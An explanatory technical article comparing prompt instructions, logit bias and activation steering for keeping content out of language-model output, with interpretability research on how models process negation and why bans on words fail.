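# Prompting versus activation steering in language models: fluency, enforcing constraints, and why negative instructions fail

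## Where a language model can be controlled, and how control is measured

A large language model is a neural network that generates text by repeatedly predicting the next small piece of it. People who build products on these models often want to keep something out of the output, such as a competitor's name or medical advice. They can attempt this in two main ways without retraining the model. Input-space control changes the text the model reads, usually by adding an instruction to the prompt. It does not directly edit the weights, which were fixed by training, or the activations, the intermediate numbers the model computes as it runs. Latent-space control alters those activations, or the model's attention, during generation. Its main form is activation steering, which adds, removes or rescales a direction in the activations.

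A negative instruction specifies what the output must not contain or do. Why such instructions fail, and whether steering works any better, depends on what happens between the prompt and the reply.

### From a prompt to the next word

The software first cuts a prompt such as "Once upon a" into tokens, the words and word fragments that make up the model's fixed vocabulary, and looks up a list of numbers, or vector, for each one. Nearly all current language models then pass these vectors through a type of network called a transformer. One run through all its layers is called a forward pass. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes the transformer component by component.

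The vector at each token position is called the residual stream, a running total that every layer reads and adds to. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) studies Gaperon, which has 32 layers and a residual stream of 4,096 numbers.

Each layer makes two additions. Attention comes first, and it is the only step that moves information between positions. An attention head at the position of "a" computes a weight for that position and for each earlier one, with the weights summing to 1. It takes a weighted sum of the vectors at those positions, after a learned transformation, and adds the result to the stream at "a". The feed-forward block comes second and works on one position at a time. It compares the vector with a large set of patterns learned in training, and the better a pattern matches, the more of that pattern's own output vector it adds. With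 x for the residual stream at one position:

x_mid = x + (sum of the attention heads' outputs)

x_new = x_mid + (output of the feed-forward block)

The vector that leaves the last layer is therefore the sum of the original token vector and everything the heads and feed-forward blocks have added. Ferrando and colleagues use this to trace a prediction back to single components. This structure also explains why activation steering can add another vector midway and have the later layers respond to it.

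Attention runs only backwards, so the last position alone has access to the whole prompt, and the model predicts the next token from there. A final matrix turns that position's vector into one raw score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function converts the logits ℓ into probabilities:

P(y) = exp(ℓ_y) / Σ exp(ℓ_y′), where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary

Tokens' relative probabilities depend only on the differences between their logits. If the logit for "time" is 3 points above the logit for "midnight", "time" is exp(3), or about 20, times as probable. The software then picks one token, typically by one of the two methods that *Failure by Interference* (2025) gives: sampling from the probabilities or taking the most probable token. If it picks "time", that token is added to the prompt, and the next forward pass starts from "Once upon a time". A forbidden word,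 once generated, is added in the same way and influences all the text after it.

### Three places to intervene

A language model can be controlled through its input text, its internal activations or its output probabilities. *Compositional Activation Steering Across Languages and Behaviors with Contextual Gates* (2026) similarly groups earlier methods by whether they work in the embedding space (the vectors that represent input tokens), the activation space or the unembedding space, where the model computes the logits.

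Anyone with a chat window can change a model's input. Developers who use an API, the interface that lets programs send requests to the model, can also send developer messages. OpenAI's *Create chat completion* reference page separates these from user messages and says they contain instructions the model "should follow, regardless of messages sent by the user". Both kinds of message reach the model as tokens. Any priority given to the developer's instructions comes from training, since nothing in the forward pass guarantees that the model will follow them.

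Activations are much harder to reach, because someone has to run the model's code and overwrite numbers partway through the computation. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) distinguishes black-box access (sending queries and reading the answers), grey-box access (a limited view of internals, such as activations or token probabilities) and white-box access (everything, including the ability to retrain). Steering requires changing activations, so being able to see them is not enough. Anyone who holds the weights can change activations, and so can a company that serves the model to others, but its customers usually can't. *Statistical Methods in Generative AI* (2025) describes the most powerful models as closed systems that outsiders can only query.

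Research on steering therefore relies on open-weight models, which anyone can download. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of control methods, used two of Google's Gemma 2 models, with roughly 2 and 9 billion parameters. *Instruction Following by Boosting Attention of Large Language Models* (Guardieiro, Stein and colleagues, 2025) ran its main tests on Meta's Llama 3 8B. As of late 2026 these models are small and old, and it is unclear how far comparisons made on them apply to the systems most people use. Prompting may well work better on larger models, since its *AxBench* score was about 50% higher on the larger Gemma than on the smaller.

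The usual tool for control at the output is logit bias, a number that the user adds to a token's logit before the softmax. It requires no access to the model's internals, and Cohen, Samanta and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frustratingly Simple Black-Box Adaptation of Language Models via Logit Bias* that major hosted APIs document such a control. OpenAI accepts values from −100 to 100 for each token on supported models, but warns that parameter support differs between models, particularly the newer reasoning ones. A bias of b multiplies the token's odds by exp(b), so a bias of −5 cuts them about 148-fold. Because a fixed bias is the same at every step, whatever the sentence is about, it cannot express a conditional rule such as "avoid this name unless the user brings it up", which a prompt states easily.

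Learned soft prompts control a model at a point between the text and the activations. Lester, Al-Rfou and Constant (2021), in *The Power of Scale for Parameter-Efficient Prompt Tuning*, put a short sequence of vectors in front of the input and trained only those vectors until the frozen model did a task well. The vectors take up positions in the input as words do, but they need not match any word. Five such vectors for a model of 11 billion parameters contain 20,480 numbers. *Prefix-Tuning* (2021) acts deeper in the model by learning the activations at the added positions.

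In *Compositional Steering of Large Language Models with Steering Tokens*, Radevski, Gashteovski and colleagues (2026) train one input vector for each behaviour, such as answering in French. The vocabulary word closest to their French vector was "French", but the cosine similarity was only 0.44 to 0.52, where 1 would mean the same direction, so the vector is related to the word but not equivalent to it. Training a vector requires gradients, which show how each number in it should change, and computing them requires access to the model's weights. A chat user also can't type the resulting vector into a prompt.

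### What a prohibition can forbid

"Do not mention pots" can mean several things. In an example from OpenAI's help page on logit bias, a user sets a bias of −100 on "pot" and asks the model to finish the sentence "To make soup, you'll need a". The response might include "saucepan" instead. The control has then worked if the rule bans only the word "pot", but not if it bans cookware as a topic.

| What the rule bans | Example | Usual check | Where the check goes wrong |
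|---|---|---|---|
| A word | "pot" | String search | Plurals, misspellings and compounds |
| A topic | Cookware | Judge model or classifier | Synonyms, allusions, borderline cases |
| A format | Capital letters, more than 50 words | Short program | Rarely, once the rule is exact |
| A behaviour | Toxic replies | Judge model or classifier | Depends on where the classifier draws the line |

Banning a word is complicated because output controls act on tokens. OpenAI notes that a heavily penalised word can still appear with different capitalisation or as a sequence of other tokens, and that biasing part of a word can affect other words that share that part. Format rules are the easiest to score. Radevski and colleagues chose rules about length, language, capitalisation and number of sentences because a program can check them, so they didn't need a judge model, which they considered costly and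 prone to error.

Much of the research measures how well a method can add a concept to a model's replies, which is the reverse of enforcing a prohibition. *AxBench*, for example, tests whether a method can make a model bring up the Golden Gate Bridge in replies on unrelated subjects. Success on this test is at best indirect evidence that the method can keep the bridge out.

### High adherence is not a guarantee

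Adherence is the share of outputs that satisfy a constraint. At 99% adherence, a single reply has only a 1% chance of violating the constraint, but 100 independent replies have about a 63% chance of including at least one violation (1 − 0.99^100). Cutting the violation rate to 0.1% lowers that chance to about 10% for 100 replies, but it is back to about 63% for 1,000.

Violations may not be independent. Suppose the whole 1% comes from one kind of question that always draws out the forbidden word. Users who ask that question will see a violation every time, while most users will never see one. The average violation rate over ordinary prompts would be the same if violations were independent, so a serious test has to include prompts that pull towards the forbidden content. The strength of this pull is called semantic pressure, which is the probability that the model would produce the forbidden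 word if nothing forbade it.

Guaranteeing that a model never produces a token requires giving that token a probability of exactly zero. Cohen and colleagues observe that softmax outputs are strictly positive for every token, so an instruction, a steering vector or a finite logit bias can make a forbidden token very unlikely but not impossible. If its chance is 1 in 10,000 per token, a 300-token reply will contain it about 3% of the time. Always choosing the most probable token removes this randomness, but any prompt that makes the forbidden token the most probable will then fail on every run. Only a hard block on the token or a filter on the finished text rules out a string completely, and a string is narrower than a topic or a behaviour.

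### Measuring what control does to the text

Fluency is how well formed and coherent a text is, judged separately from whether it obeys a rule or answers the question. The cheapest measure is perplexity. A language model reads the text and assigns each token a probability p, given the tokens before it. The log-perplexity, which *A Training-free Method for LLM Text Attribution* (2025) defines for a text of N tokens, is the average negative log probability:

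log-perplexity = −(1/N) Σ log p_n

Perplexity is the exponential of this figure. If every token had a probability of 1/4, the perplexity would be 4, as though the model were choosing among four equally likely tokens. Lower perplexity means more predictable text, but predictability is a poor measure of quality, since one sentence repeated fifty times has very low perplexity and a good line of poetry may have high perplexity. The result also depends on which model does the scoring. Perplexity can also mislead when testing prohibitions, because avoiding a common word forces the use of a rarer one, which can raise perplexity even when the sentence reads well.

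Wang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Prompt Engineering*, instead compute fluency from n-grams (runs of n consecutive words or tokens). These counts catch repetition but can miss scrambled word order. The reported scores range from about 3.6 to 5.5, on a scale unrelated to the 0-to-2 ratings common elsewhere.

Those ratings come from a judge, a second language model that grades each reply. In *AxBench*, the judge rates each reply 0, 1 or 2 on each of three criteria: how well it incorporates the concept, how closely it relates to the instruction, and how fluent it is. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) defines a fluency score of 0 as text that is not fluent, 1 as text with noticeable errors or awkward phrasing, and 2 as text with minor issues at most. Benchmark designers try to keep the ratings separate. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation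 Steering* (2026) obtains each rating in a separate call to the judge, and its concept prompt tells the judge to disregard grammar and coherence. The fluency prompt in *How Relations Impose Embedding-Space Structure* (2026) tells the judge to ignore topic, concept and instructions, so a well-written paragraph on the wrong subject can get full marks for fluency.

A three-step scale is also coarse, and averaging loses more detail. Guardieiro and colleagues tuned each method for accuracy while keeping average fluency at 1 or above. An average of 1 can mean that every reply is slightly clumsy, or that half are perfect and half are gibberish. The three ratings also don't measure how similar the replies are to one another, so *MAxBench* (2026) adds a diversity score. A model steered towards animals gets less credit if it mentions the same one every time. Yang and colleagues test the widest range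 of effects, adding knowledge, mathematics, social bias, truthfulness and resistance to misuse. Steering might damage any of these while the prose stays smooth.

To rank methods, *AxBench* combines the three ratings in a harmonic mean. With C for concept, R for relevance and F for fluency:

overall = 3 / (1/C + 1/R + 1/F), or 0 if any of the three is 0

A single low rating lowers the harmonic mean much more than it lowers an ordinary average. Scores of 2, 2 and 0.2 give 3 / (0.5 + 0.5 + 5) = 0.5, where the ordinary average would be 1.4. No judge on this scale gives a single reply 0.2, so that score must be an average over several replies, and the result then depends on whether the harmonic mean is taken before or after averaging. Suppose ten replies all score 2 for concept and relevance, but one scores 2 for fluency and the other nine score 0. The harmonic mean of the three averages is 0.5.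 Yang and colleagues compute the harmonic mean for each reply and then average the results, which gives 0.2.

The concept rating is higher when the concept is present, so a reply that perfectly obeys a ban on the concept would get 0 overall. A test of prohibitions therefore has to reverse that rating. Steering also has a setting that a plain prompt lacks, the steering strength, which multiplies the steering vector. Wu and colleagues tried 14 strengths for each concept, chose the best on five instructions and reported the score on five others. Choosing and reporting on the same replies would have inflated steering's score.

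### The common view, taken apart

Many accounts describe a trade-off in which prompts keep the text fluent but enforce prohibitions poorly, while steering enforces them better but damages the text. Parts of this view appear in the research literature. Wang and colleagues call prompts sensitive to minor changes and steering more robust and precise. Radevski and colleagues call prompting "very brittle" because prompts with the same meaning produce inconsistent behaviour. Guardieiro and colleagues, however, start from earlier findings that latent steering often does worse than a simple instruction.

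The view combines at least five claims. Each could be true for a banned word but false for a banned topic, or vice versa.

1. Adding a negative instruction leaves fluency roughly where it was.
2. Negative instructions have low adherence, partly because of priming: mentioning a word, even to forbid it, raises its probability.
3. On the same model and for the same prohibition, steering reaches higher adherence than a well-written instruction.
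4. At equal adherence, steering costs more in fluency, or in the model's other abilities, than an instruction does.
5. When somebody rewords the prompt, or the user's text contradicts the rule, adherence falls further under an instruction than under steering.

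## How language models process the word "not"

A negative instruction can only work if "not", or a word like it, changes what the model computes. *Can Large Language Models Truly Understand Prompts?* (Jang, Ye and Seo, 2022) gave good reason to doubt that it did. The researchers took nine standard tests, such as choosing a natural ending for a story, and reversed the request, so that the model had to choose an unnatural ending. Models often did the original task anyway. Larger versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 and Meta's OPT did better on the original prompts and worse on the reversed ones, and the average of the two scores stayed near 50% at every size. Three 13-year-olds attempted some of the same tasks, and the best method trailed them by an average of 31.3%. However, the reversed prompts asked for an "incorrect", "inappropriate" or "unnatural" answer, and none of them contained the word "not".

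Training models to follow instructions has since helped. Truong, Baldwin and colleagues (2023) tested GPT-3 and its successor InstructGPT in *Language models are not naysayers*. According to Hasan, Greff and Grissom (2026), in *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators*, the tests showed that larger models were no more sensitive to negation, and sometimes less, until fine-tuning on instructions eased the problem. Tests have also become more precise. A model that gets a negated question wrong may have mishandled "not", or it may lack the relevant fact. Kim, Koo and Lim (2025), in *Semantic Inversion, Identical Replies*, therefore focused on models that answer the positive version of a question correctly but fail to reverse their answer for the negated version. They call this failure negation blindness.

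### The same question with and without "not"

Yoon, Lim and colleagues (October 2026) applied the same principle to newer models in *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* They paired questions such as "What is the capital of Spain?" and "What is not the capital of Spain?" A model that answers "Madrid" to the plain question should answer the negated one with any other city.

The questions come from six existing benchmarks: PopQA and RippleEdits for factual recall, PhantomWiki and SynthWorlds for logical reasoning, and GQA and PTR for questions about images. A program inserted "not", "n't", "never" or "by no means" into each question, producing 126,756 pairs. GPT-5.6 Luna, a closed OpenAI model, then checked the pairs and rejected 17% because the negated question was ungrammatical, was ambiguous or changed the meaning beyond the negation. Most of the questions with such a change in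 meaning used "never", which adds a reference to time. That left 105,048 pairs, half of them for testing.

Yoon and colleagues tested six open-weight models and two closed ones. They scored a model on the negated question only if it had answered the plain version correctly.

| Model | Plain question correct (%) | Answer changed under negation (%) | New answer of the right kind (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
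| Llama 3.1 8B | 39.3 | 28.9 | 87.2 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 32.6 | 39.1 | 94.3 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 32.4 | 46.0 | 93.4 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 41.9 | 47.4 | 96.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 52.3 | 48.0 | 95.5 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 47.2 | 52.9 | 96.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 54.3 | 60.3 | 95.3 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 44.8 | 62.6 | 97.8 |

Models repeated their original answer in 37.4% to 71.1% of cases. Larger Gemma models did better than smaller ones, the reverse of the 2022 pattern. When a model changed its answer, the new one was nearly always of the right kind, such as another city.

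On average across the open models, the higher the probability of the original answer, the more often the model repeated it when the question was negated, though the strength of this pattern varied between models. Models also tended to give particular answers to negated questions, a preference Yoon and colleagues call "negation bias". For example, a model that tends to say "Paris" when asked which city is not a country's capital will answer correctly for Spain but not for France. In 42 of 44 combinations of model and benchmark, answers changed less often when the preferred answer was also the one to exclude.

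### From "not" to "Paris"

Yoon and colleagues studied how "not" takes effect in four of the open models, chiefly Gemma 3 12B, using questions where the model had successfully switched to a new answer. They used activation patching, which copies an activation from one run of the model into another to test its effect. The two runs were on the plain and the negated question, and the copied activation was the part of the attention output that comes from one group of words.

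They measured each effect on the gap between the two answers. If the model says "Madrid" to the plain question and "Paris" to the negated one, the gap for a prompt x is:

g(x) = log P(Paris | x) − log P(Madrid | x)

Negation raises this gap. An edit to the negated run is scored by how far it brings the gap back down:

shift = (g_negated − g_edited) / (g_negated − g_plain)

A shift of 0% means the edit had no effect, and 100% means it fully restored the preference that the model had without "not".

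The information reaches the last token of the prompt, where the model forms its answer, in two steps. In layers 8 to 11 of Gemma 3 12B, attention carries it from "not" to the words that specify the kind of answer, here "the capital of". In layers 22 to 25, attention carries it from those words to the last token. Patching the first path gave a shift of 15.1%, and patching the second gave 21.9%. Patching the direct path from "not" to the last token never gave more than 1.3%.

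By the time it arrives, the effect of "not" looks much the same whatever the question. Subtracting the residual stream of the plain run from that of the negated run gives one difference vector per pair, and at layer 22 these vectors had an average cosine similarity of 0.853 to their mean. Yoon and colleagues call this mean difference the negation signal. It is a difference-in-means vector of the kind that activation steering uses, and they tested it by steering. With h for the residual stream at the last prompt token, d for the negation signal and β for the steering strength, they replaced h with:

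h′ = h − βd

If d encodes the "not", removing d should make the model answer as though the word were absent. In Gemma 3 12B, removing it restored the original answer in up to 48.6% of cases. At strength 1 in layer 24, it did so in 41.8% of cases, compared with 4.6% without intervention.

The other models gave mixed results. The share of original answers rose from 13.8% to 40.1% in Gemma 3 4B and from 1.1% to 11.6% in Qwen3.5 9B, but barely changed in Llama 3.1 8B, from 19.6% to 19.7%. The Llama and Qwen tests used layer 24, while the effect on the gap peaked at layers 13 and 18, which accounts for some of these results. But in a follow-up nearer those peaks, with the edit repeated throughout generation, Llama returned the original answer in only 21.3% of cases and Qwen in 11.1%. A single shared direction explains a good deal of how Gemma processes "not", but so far much less of how Llama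 and Qwen do.

After the signal reaches the last token, some attention heads retrieve the original answer less. One head in layer 31 of Gemma 3 12B gave 36.3% of its attention to words that point to the answer, such as "Spain", on plain questions and 8.6% on negated ones. Other heads attend more to the category words, and their output favours cities in general rather than a particular one. Some feed-forward neurons, each corresponding to one learned pattern in a feed-forward block, then promote particular candidates such as "Paris". These neurons tend to promote the same candidates whatever the original answer was.

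Resetting these components to their values on the plain question confirmed that they matter. Resetting five heads shifted the gap by 21.4%, resetting 256 neurons shifted it by 24.7%, and resetting both shifted it by 35.2%. Resetting equal numbers of random heads and neurons shifted it by 2.1% and 0.1%. The neurons worked mainly by making "Madrid" less likely, so the description of them as promoting an alternative needs qualifying. When Yoon and colleagues doubled the neurons' response to "not", the log-probability of the original answer, "Madrid", fell by 8.26, and that of the new answer, "Paris", fell by 1.06. "Paris" gained on "Madrid" because it fell less.

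A last experiment separated information in the residual stream about the type of answer a question calls for from information about which answer of that type the model is most likely to give. Negation left the type of answer largely intact but changed which answer was most favoured. The shift was in a similar direction for all questions in a category, towards the model's usual answer to negated questions. This fits the negation bias, in which the model shifts towards "Paris" even when "Paris" is the answer to avoid.

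### Why the correction fails

The same changes occur when Gemma 3 12B repeats "Madrid", but they are smaller. In failures, the layer-31 head's attention to the answer words fell from 38.1% to 17.2%, about twice the final level in successes. Yoon and colleagues conclude that negation fails when the correction is too weak to overturn a well-supported answer.

Their own tests support this only in part. They took 606 repeated answers and strengthened the correction in two ways. When they cut what five answer-retrieving heads took from the answer words, 94.9% of the repetitions remained. When they doubled the neurons' response, 58.6% remained, and doing both still left 57.6%. They also could not show, in any of the four models, that these heads supported the original answer more strongly in failures than in successes. Nobody has yet shown that stronger retrieval is the reason confidence predicts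 repetition.

Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How Language Models Process Negation*, attribute the errors to a competing process instead. They gave six open-weight models sentences to complete, such as "An animal that is not an amphibian is a", and checked which of two answers had the higher logit. The right answer did in 92% to 97% of plain sentences but only 45% to 58% of negated ones. Inserting the negation still moved the logits in the right direction at least 95% of the time, so the models did register it. The errors came from attention in the middle-to-late layers, which promotes words associated with the topic, such as "frog" with "amphibian". Blocking that attention raised accuracy on negated sentences from 50.5% to 67.8% in Llama 3.1 8B and from 45.2% to 65.9% in Mistral 7B. These figures are slightly inflated because they come from whichever layer worked best on the same sentences.

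The two accounts also differ on what happens when negation works. Zhou and colleagues found that the model mostly builds a representation of the negated phrase, so that "not a gas" promotes "solid". They saw signs of this in over 80% of examples, and signs that the model suppressed the original concept in just over 30%. In the experiments on Gemma, suppression of the original answer was the larger effect. The tasks may explain the difference, since "not a gas" leaves two obvious possibilities that a model can represent directly, while "not the capital of Spain" leaves every other city.

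### The comparison with people

Yoon and colleagues contrast this with an account of human negation from psychology, in which a person who reads "not the capital of Spain" thinks of Madrid and uses that knowledge to work out what to exclude. The models instead weaken the retrieval of "Madrid" and shift towards an answer they favour, without reliably adjusting that choice to the answer they need to exclude.

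They tested no people themselves, and the human evidence is more mixed than the contrast suggests. One study they cite, by Fischler and colleagues in 1983, recorded the N400, an electrical brain response that is larger for unexpected words. According to *What BERT is not* (Ettinger, 2019), the responses showed that people expected "bird" after both "A robin is a" and "A robin is not a". So "not" can fail to change people's immediate expectations too, whatever they decide a moment later. People also tend to stay within the category. *Pragmatic Reasoning in GPT Models* reports that they tend to follow a negated statement with a similar alternative, and that chat models closely resemble them in this.

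### Training a stronger correction

If the correction is too weak, training might strengthen it. The method that Yoon and colleagues propose, Adaptive Logit Inversion Training (ALiT), takes the change that "not" already makes to the logits and exaggerates it:

target = ℓ_plain + β(ℓ_negated − ℓ_plain), with β ≥ 1

At β = 1, the target is the model's existing output for the negated question. ALiT uses the smallest β, up to 20, at which another token outscores the original answer by the same margin that the original answer had over the next-highest token on the plain question. The correction is therefore larger when the model was more confident in its original answer.

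Suppose "Madrid" has a logit of 10 and "Paris" 6 on the plain question, a lead of 4 for "Madrid". On the negated question, the logits are 8 and 7. The model still outputs "Madrid", but "not" has changed the logits by −2 and +1. Multiplying these changes by 2.67 and adding them to the plain question's logits gives about 4.7 for "Madrid" and 8.7 for "Paris", which now leads by 4. Training moves the model's prediction on the negated question towards these target logits and penalises any change in its answers to plain questions.

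Yoon and colleagues trained Gemma 3 12B on PopQA alone and compared ALiT with three standard methods. Supervised fine-tuning trains the model to give a specified alternative answer. Unlikelihood training lowers the probability of the original answer. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the model to prefer the alternative to the original. On unseen PopQA questions, ALiT raised the share of changed answers from 58.1% to 96.6%. The table gives results on the other five benchmarks. Diversity is 100% minus the share of the most common answer in each category, and general ability is the average score on four unrelated tests.

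| Training | Answer changed (%) | Right kind (%) | Diversity (%) | General ability (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.9 | 96.6 | 80.1 | 78.04 |
| ALiT | 85.0 | 97.6 | 76.3 | 77.68 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 86.5 | 99.1 | 39.1 | 76.98 |
| Unlikelihood | 89.4 | 57.7 | 84.5 | 77.95 |
| DPO | 99.2 | 52.6 | 83.7 | 77.36 |

ALiT lowered general ability by about a third of a point and diversity by four points. Unlikelihood training lowered general ability even less, but over 40% of its changed answers were of the wrong kind. Supervised fine-tuning made the model rely on a few stock answers, which worsened negation bias. Where the favourite was also the answer to exclude, supervised fine-tuning reduced the share of changed answers from 34.2% to 18.8%, while ALiT raised it from 34.2% to 40.2%. Where the favourite was a different answer, ALiT raised the share from 53.2% to 67.1%. Both ALiT figures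 are well below its overall rates, so this breakdown must select or weight the questions differently, and the direction of the changes is more reliable than their size.

### What an odd question measures

People rarely ask "What is not the capital of Spain?", so a sensible reader might assume a typo and answer "Madrid", which the benchmark would count as a failure. The validation did not remove this problem, because the judge was told to assess grammar and disregard naturalness.

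Hasan and colleagues show how much such wording can matter. They asked 29 models yes-or-no questions about simple inferences, such as whether someone who must be at the party will probably be there. "Is it incorrect that...?" and "Is it not correct that...?" have the same literal meaning. But Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 78.5% on questions with "incorrect" or "invalid" and 17.5% on those with "not", and Claude Opus 4.7 dropped from 78.1% to 20.8%. Guessing would have scored about 50%, so these models were not answering at random. Sonnet said "yes" to 84.5% of the "not" questions. People often answer "Is it not correct that...?" the same way, because it can be used to invite agreement. Hasan and colleagues acknowledge this ambiguity.

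Some failures persist with ordinary wording. Elkins and Chun (2026), in *Framing Instability in LLM Ethical Stance*, asked 16 models whether they agreed with proposals such as "He should rob the store" or "He should not rob the store". They counted agreement with "should" and disagreement with "should not" as endorsing the act. Endorsement by four small open-weight models rose from 24% to 77% when the proposal contained "not". It rose from 25% to 34% among American commercial models but fell from 37% to 21% among a mostly commercial group of Chinese models. This measure overstates real endorsement, as human coders disagreed with 38% of the cases it counted. Reasoning before answering seems to help, since the reasoning version of Grok 4.1 was 57% less sensitive to the framing than the version without it. Elkins and Chun stress that they tested judgements about proposals, not obedience to instructions.

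The strongest evidence against a general inability to handle "not" comes from *Not What You Meant* (Bao, Mensfelt and colleagues, 2026), which tested models on logic puzzles built from rules such as "proposition x is true if proposition y is not true". Many were arranged in loops so that the answer depends on which formal meaning of "not" applies. When the prompt specified the meaning, Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol answered every puzzle correctly under all four meanings tested. Three open-weight models scored between 31% and 74%, depending on the model and the meaning.

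Claude Sonnet 5 also repeated its answer in about 40% of the negated questions about capitals and similar facts. Its perfect score on the puzzles implies that it can process "not". The difference is probably that the puzzles make clear that "not" matters and how to apply it, while the negated questions are odd enough that the model can treat "not" as a mistake.

Like the puzzles, a prohibition such as "do not mention Madrid" is a normal request with an obvious purpose, but none of these experiments tested one. Yoon and colleagues built an instruction-style version of their questions but removed it from the benchmark. Their training results suggest that the two skills may be separate. ALiT greatly increased the rate at which Gemma changed its answers, but Gemma's score on IFEval, which tests whether a model follows instructions that a program can check, rose only from 80.2% to 80.4%. However,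 IFEval covers many kinds of instruction, so its overall score might not reflect a change in how well the model obeys prohibitions.

Unlike these questions, a ban such as "Do not mention Madrid" also puts the forbidden word in the prompt, where attention can pick it up directly. "What is not the capital of Spain?" never mentions Madrid, so priming by the word can't explain why models answer "Madrid", and the model's knowledge is enough to produce that answer.

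## Why a model produces a word it was told to avoid

The instruction "Do not mention Madrid" should make the word "Madrid" less likely, but it can also make it more likely, because language models tend to repeat what is in their prompts. A ban can therefore fail because naming the word raised its probability, which is called priming, or because the instruction did too little to suppress a word the model was already likely to produce. Weak suppression accounts for more of the failures that researchers have measured closely, although priming is the popular explanation.

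Those measurements come from *Semantic Gravity Wells* (Rana, 2026), which studied Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open-weight chat model with 7 billion parameters. In the first version of the paper, the measure of pressure counted some spellings twice, the patching experiment reused data that earlier steps had altered, and Rana never checked whether the supposed signs of failure also appeared in successes. Rana lists these errors in the corrected version and reran every experiment with corrected code, so any figure quoted from the first version is unreliable.

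### How likely the word was to begin with

Rana collected 2,500 prompts that each have one natural one-word answer, such as "The capital of France is ___". They cover idioms, facts, common sense, short descriptions and surreal sentences, with 500 of each. A judge model answered every candidate prompt without seeing the intended word, and Rana kept only the prompts for which the judge's best answer was that word.

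Each prompt had two forms. The plain form asked for exactly one English word, and the banned form added "Do not use the word 'Paris' anywhere in your answer." The model answered each banned form 16 times with random sampling, which gave 40,000 answers.

Rana measures semantic pressure, written P0, as the probability that the answer to the plain prompt begins with the forbidden word, adding up the ways to write it:

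P0 = Σ P(v) · P(end | v), where the sum runs over the spellings v

The spellings are "Paris", "paris" and "PARIS", each with and without a space in front. P(v) is the probability that the model begins its answer with spelling v. P(end | v) is the probability that the word ends there, so "Parisian" doesn't count.

A curve fitted to all 40,000 answers gives the chance p that an answer violates the ban:

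p = σ(−2.95 + 2.76·P0), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z))

At P0 = 0.1 the bracket comes to −2.67, and p is about 6%. At P0 = 0.9 it comes to −0.47, and p is about 39%. The measured rates are close to the curve:

| Semantic pressure | Prompts | Answers with the forbidden word (%) | Curve at the middle of the band (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.2 | 1,004 | 5 | 6 |
| 0.2 to 0.4 | 165 | 14 | 11 |
| 0.4 to 0.6 | 146 | 21 | 17 |
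| 0.6 to 0.8 | 282 | 22 | 27 |
| 0.8 to 1 | 903 | 44 | 39 |

The violation rate doubles between the last two bands, a steeper rise than the curve predicts. Individual prompts also vary a great deal, so although pressure predicts the average rate for a group of prompts well, it is a poor guide to whether a particular ban will hold.

Even in the highest band, the model avoided the forbidden word 56% of the time, although it would nearly always have given that word without the ban. The ban rules out the only correct answer, and the one-word limit rules out paraphrases such as "the city on the Seine", so the model can comply only by giving a worse answer. A ban on a word in ordinary prose is rarely this demanding.

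### Where the suppression fails

Rana classed each prompt as a failure or a success using the answer the model gives under the ban when it always picks the most probable token. That answer contained the forbidden word for 624 prompts (failures) and did not for 1,876 (successes). The amount of suppression is P0 − P1, where P1 is the word's probability under the ban, calculated in the same way as P0.

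Failures have much higher pressure on average than successes (0.80 against 0.39), so Rana compared the two groups within each pressure band. At pressures of 0.8 and above, the ban lowered the word's probability by 0.90 in successes but by only 0.19 in failures. Rana acknowledges that part of this gap follows from the definition of failure, since a prompt counts as a failure only if the forbidden word is still the model's top answer, which requires a high P1.

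At pressures below 0.2, the ban lowered the word's probability by 0.02 in successes and raised it by 0.41 in failures. Most of this change of sign probably follows from the definition, although Rana argues that it goes beyond what the definition requires. A word with a probability below 0.2 can seldom become the top answer unless something raises it, so nearly any failure in this band will show a rise. The ban failed on only 62 of the 1,004 prompts in the band, which is more informative than the change of sign. Across the whole band, the rises and falls almost cancelled out, so the average probability barely changed.

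Rana then used the logit lens to trace the forbidden word's probability through the model's 28 layers, numbered 0 to 27. The logit lens applies the model's final matrix to the residual stream after each layer, which roughly shows what the model would predict if it stopped there. With or without the ban, the forbidden word has almost no probability up to layer 21, and its probability rises in layers 22 to 27.

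For high-pressure prompts without the ban, the word's probability climbs to 0.94 in the prompts that will fail and 0.93 in those that will succeed, so the two groups look alike. With the ban, it still reaches 0.86 in failures. In successes it rises until about layer 25 and then falls to 0.22. (The logit lens follows only the word's first token, which other words can share, so 0.22 overstates the chance of the whole word.)

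In these layers, the feed-forward blocks raise the forbidden word's logit and the attention heads lower it. Since their outputs are added together, Rana could calculate how much each part contributes. At layer 27, for high-pressure prompts under the ban, the feed-forward block added 9.7 in successes and 12.4 in failures, while attention subtracted 1.2 in successes and 0.8 in failures. Without the ban, the contributions were nearly identical for successes and failures.

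So the ban works mainly by weakening the feed-forward push towards the word, and attention's push against it is small by comparison. The feed-forward neurons in the negation circuit that Yoon and colleagues traced in Gemma also worked mainly by making the original answer less likely. A difference of 2.8 logits would multiply the forbidden word's odds by about 16 if every other word's logit stayed the same, but the word's actual probability also depends on how much the same blocks add to the logits of other words.

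### Swapping activations between the two runs

Activation patching tests whether these late layers cause the outcome. Rana took 250 prompts, half of them failures, with equal numbers from each pressure band. Rana ran the model on each prompt with and without the ban, then copied the residual stream at one layer, at the position where the answer begins, from the run without the ban into the run with it.

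In successes, this swap should remove the suppression and raise the word's probability. It did so near the end of the model, by 0.24 at layer 26 and 0.38 at layer 27. In failures, the same swap lowered the probability, by as much as 0.15 at layer 24. Swaps before layer 18 changed almost nothing in either group, since later layers could still get information about the ban from other positions in the prompt. Replacing only one layer's attention output never changed the probability by more than 0.10.

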